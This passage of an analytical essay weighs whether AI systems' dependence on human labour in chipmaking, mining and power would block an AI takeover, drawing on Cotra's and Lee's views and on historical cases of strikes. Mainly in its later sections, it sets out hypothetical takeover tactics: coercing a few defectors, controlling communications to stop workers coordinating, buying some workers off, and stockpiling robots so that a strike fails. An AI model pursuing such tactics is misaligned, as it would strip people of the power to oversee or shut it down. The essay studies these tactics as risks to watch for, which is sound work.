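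Chipmaking still employs many people. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* puts TSMC's workforce at 51,000 in 2019, so it has grown by almost two-thirds. In the United States, about 368,400 people made semiconductors and electronic components in March 2026. *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)*, from AMTEC, a staffing firm with an interest in shortages, says that process engineers, equipment technicians and skilled operators are in shortest supply. But total employment is a poor measure of how much the machines could do alone, because a company that hires more people while it automates may simply be making more chips.

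### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would matter over the next two or three years. They disagree mainly about specialised machines, such as self-driving lorries and robotic arms bolted to a factory floor.

| Observation | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands improve quickly | Self-sufficiency looks closer | Useful, but cheap robots with crude hands could already do most tasks |
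| Factories make many more humanoids, which are cheaper and easier to repair | Self-sufficiency looks closer | His forecast was probably too slow |
| Specialised machines spread, but humanoids remain rare | The AI industry is still automating | People will probably remain essential |
| General-purpose robot software stops improving | The robot route will take longer | Consistent with his forecast |

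Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading the lorry. If this continues, production could grow enormously and still require some people. The warning sign Lee looks for is humanoids replacing a growing share of workers. Humanoid shipments have grown quickly, but he doesn't count robots that people buy for research or marketing.

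### Counting the people

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may be more useful to policymakers. She proposes tracking how many people the AI population still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. She would like someone to record what people and machines do at each stage of the AI industry, from mines to power stations. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and air-conditioning technicians among the workers data centres can't do without, but it doesn't show how few would be enough.

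The number matters because an AI would need only that many people to work for it, not the support of humanity in general. If it needed 50 million people, that would be about one person in 160, and if it needed 10,000, one in 800,000. Cotra points out that when the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced people could be enough.

Recruiting enough people would be harder if the work required rare skills. If only 50,000 people in the world could do it, an AI that needed 10,000 of them would have to win over one in five, and it couldn't choose only the people who liked the idea. Cotra therefore also wants to know whether the remaining workers would have to be experts, or whether an AI could guide anyone through the work with a camera and an earpiece. The beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial got little measurable benefit from AI advice, so for now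 there may be far fewer suitable people than willing ones.

Lee doesn't think the number of people needed will fall to thousands, because the work is too scattered. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile that the AI relies on, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%.

The number of people an AI population needs depends on how long each site can wait for a worker. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so 10,000 sites would need about 42,000 people, even if each site had only a few minutes of work a day. If each site needed only one visit a month, and a visit took a day including travel, a person working 20 days a month could look after 20 sites, and 10,000 sites would need only 500 people. An AI could make more sites able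 to wait by keeping spare parts, stockpiling materials and installing two machines where one would do. It could also stop making most of what a modern economy produces, since it needs no clothes or restaurants for itself.

Lee is probably right about an economy arranged as it is today, where companies count on being able to call somebody for help. His argument is weaker for an AI that has years to rearrange the economy and accepts some waste. Even so, 500 travelling technicians would need vehicles, fuel, food and doctors, so the count should also include the people who provide them.

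### Whether dependence prevents control

AIs might be able to take over even while they need millions of people to keep them running. Those people could shut the AIs down by all stopping work, but human rulers depend on their subjects' labour too, and few kings lost power because the farmers stopped farming. In some Caribbean colonies, enslaved people did nearly all the work and outnumbered free people by about ten to one, yet slavery there lasted for well over a century. Cotra herself considers it plausible that AIs could take over and keep firm control while still needing humans for important physical tasks.

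Each human worker decides separately whether to keep working. A single electrician who refuses loses her pay, or worse, without turning anything off, so refusing makes sense for her only if she expects enough others to join. An AI that controlled communications could make it hard for workers to coordinate, and it could pay some of them well to keep going. It might not have to threaten anyone, because a strike that shut down the data centres by shutting down the grid would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

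Withdrawing labour has sometimes defeated a takeover. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, a general strike spread across Germany and many civil servants refused the new rulers' orders. The coup collapsed within days. The strikers had a legitimate government to support, trade unions to organise them, and an opponent with no replacement workers and no time to find any. People resisting an AI might have the first two advantages if they acted while their governments and unions still functioned.

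Timing would also matter in the strike itself. Suppose an AI's electricity would last 10 days without repair crews, the crews could stay on strike for 20 days, and the AI would need 60 days to train and equip replacements. The strike would probably work. If the AI had enough robots in storage to replace the crews in five days, the same strike would fail, even though the AI had depended on those crews until the day they walked out. A count of people at work can therefore overstate their leverage, which depends on how long the AI would take to manage without them.

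This leverage may get people better treatment without giving them control. An AI that needs skilled technicians has a reason to pay them well and keep them healthy, and the technicians may decide that this is better than a fight. They would also know that their position was getting weaker. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about a future in which humans remain in charge, arguing that people can now refuse to work if the offer is too stingy but will lose this leverage once machines can do the work. AI Impacts warns that people could lose power because AIs outcompete them as workers, without any AI killing anyone.

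Workers would have the most leverage while an AI still needed tens of millions of them, but at that stage many might see no reason to strike, because the AI would still be behaving well.
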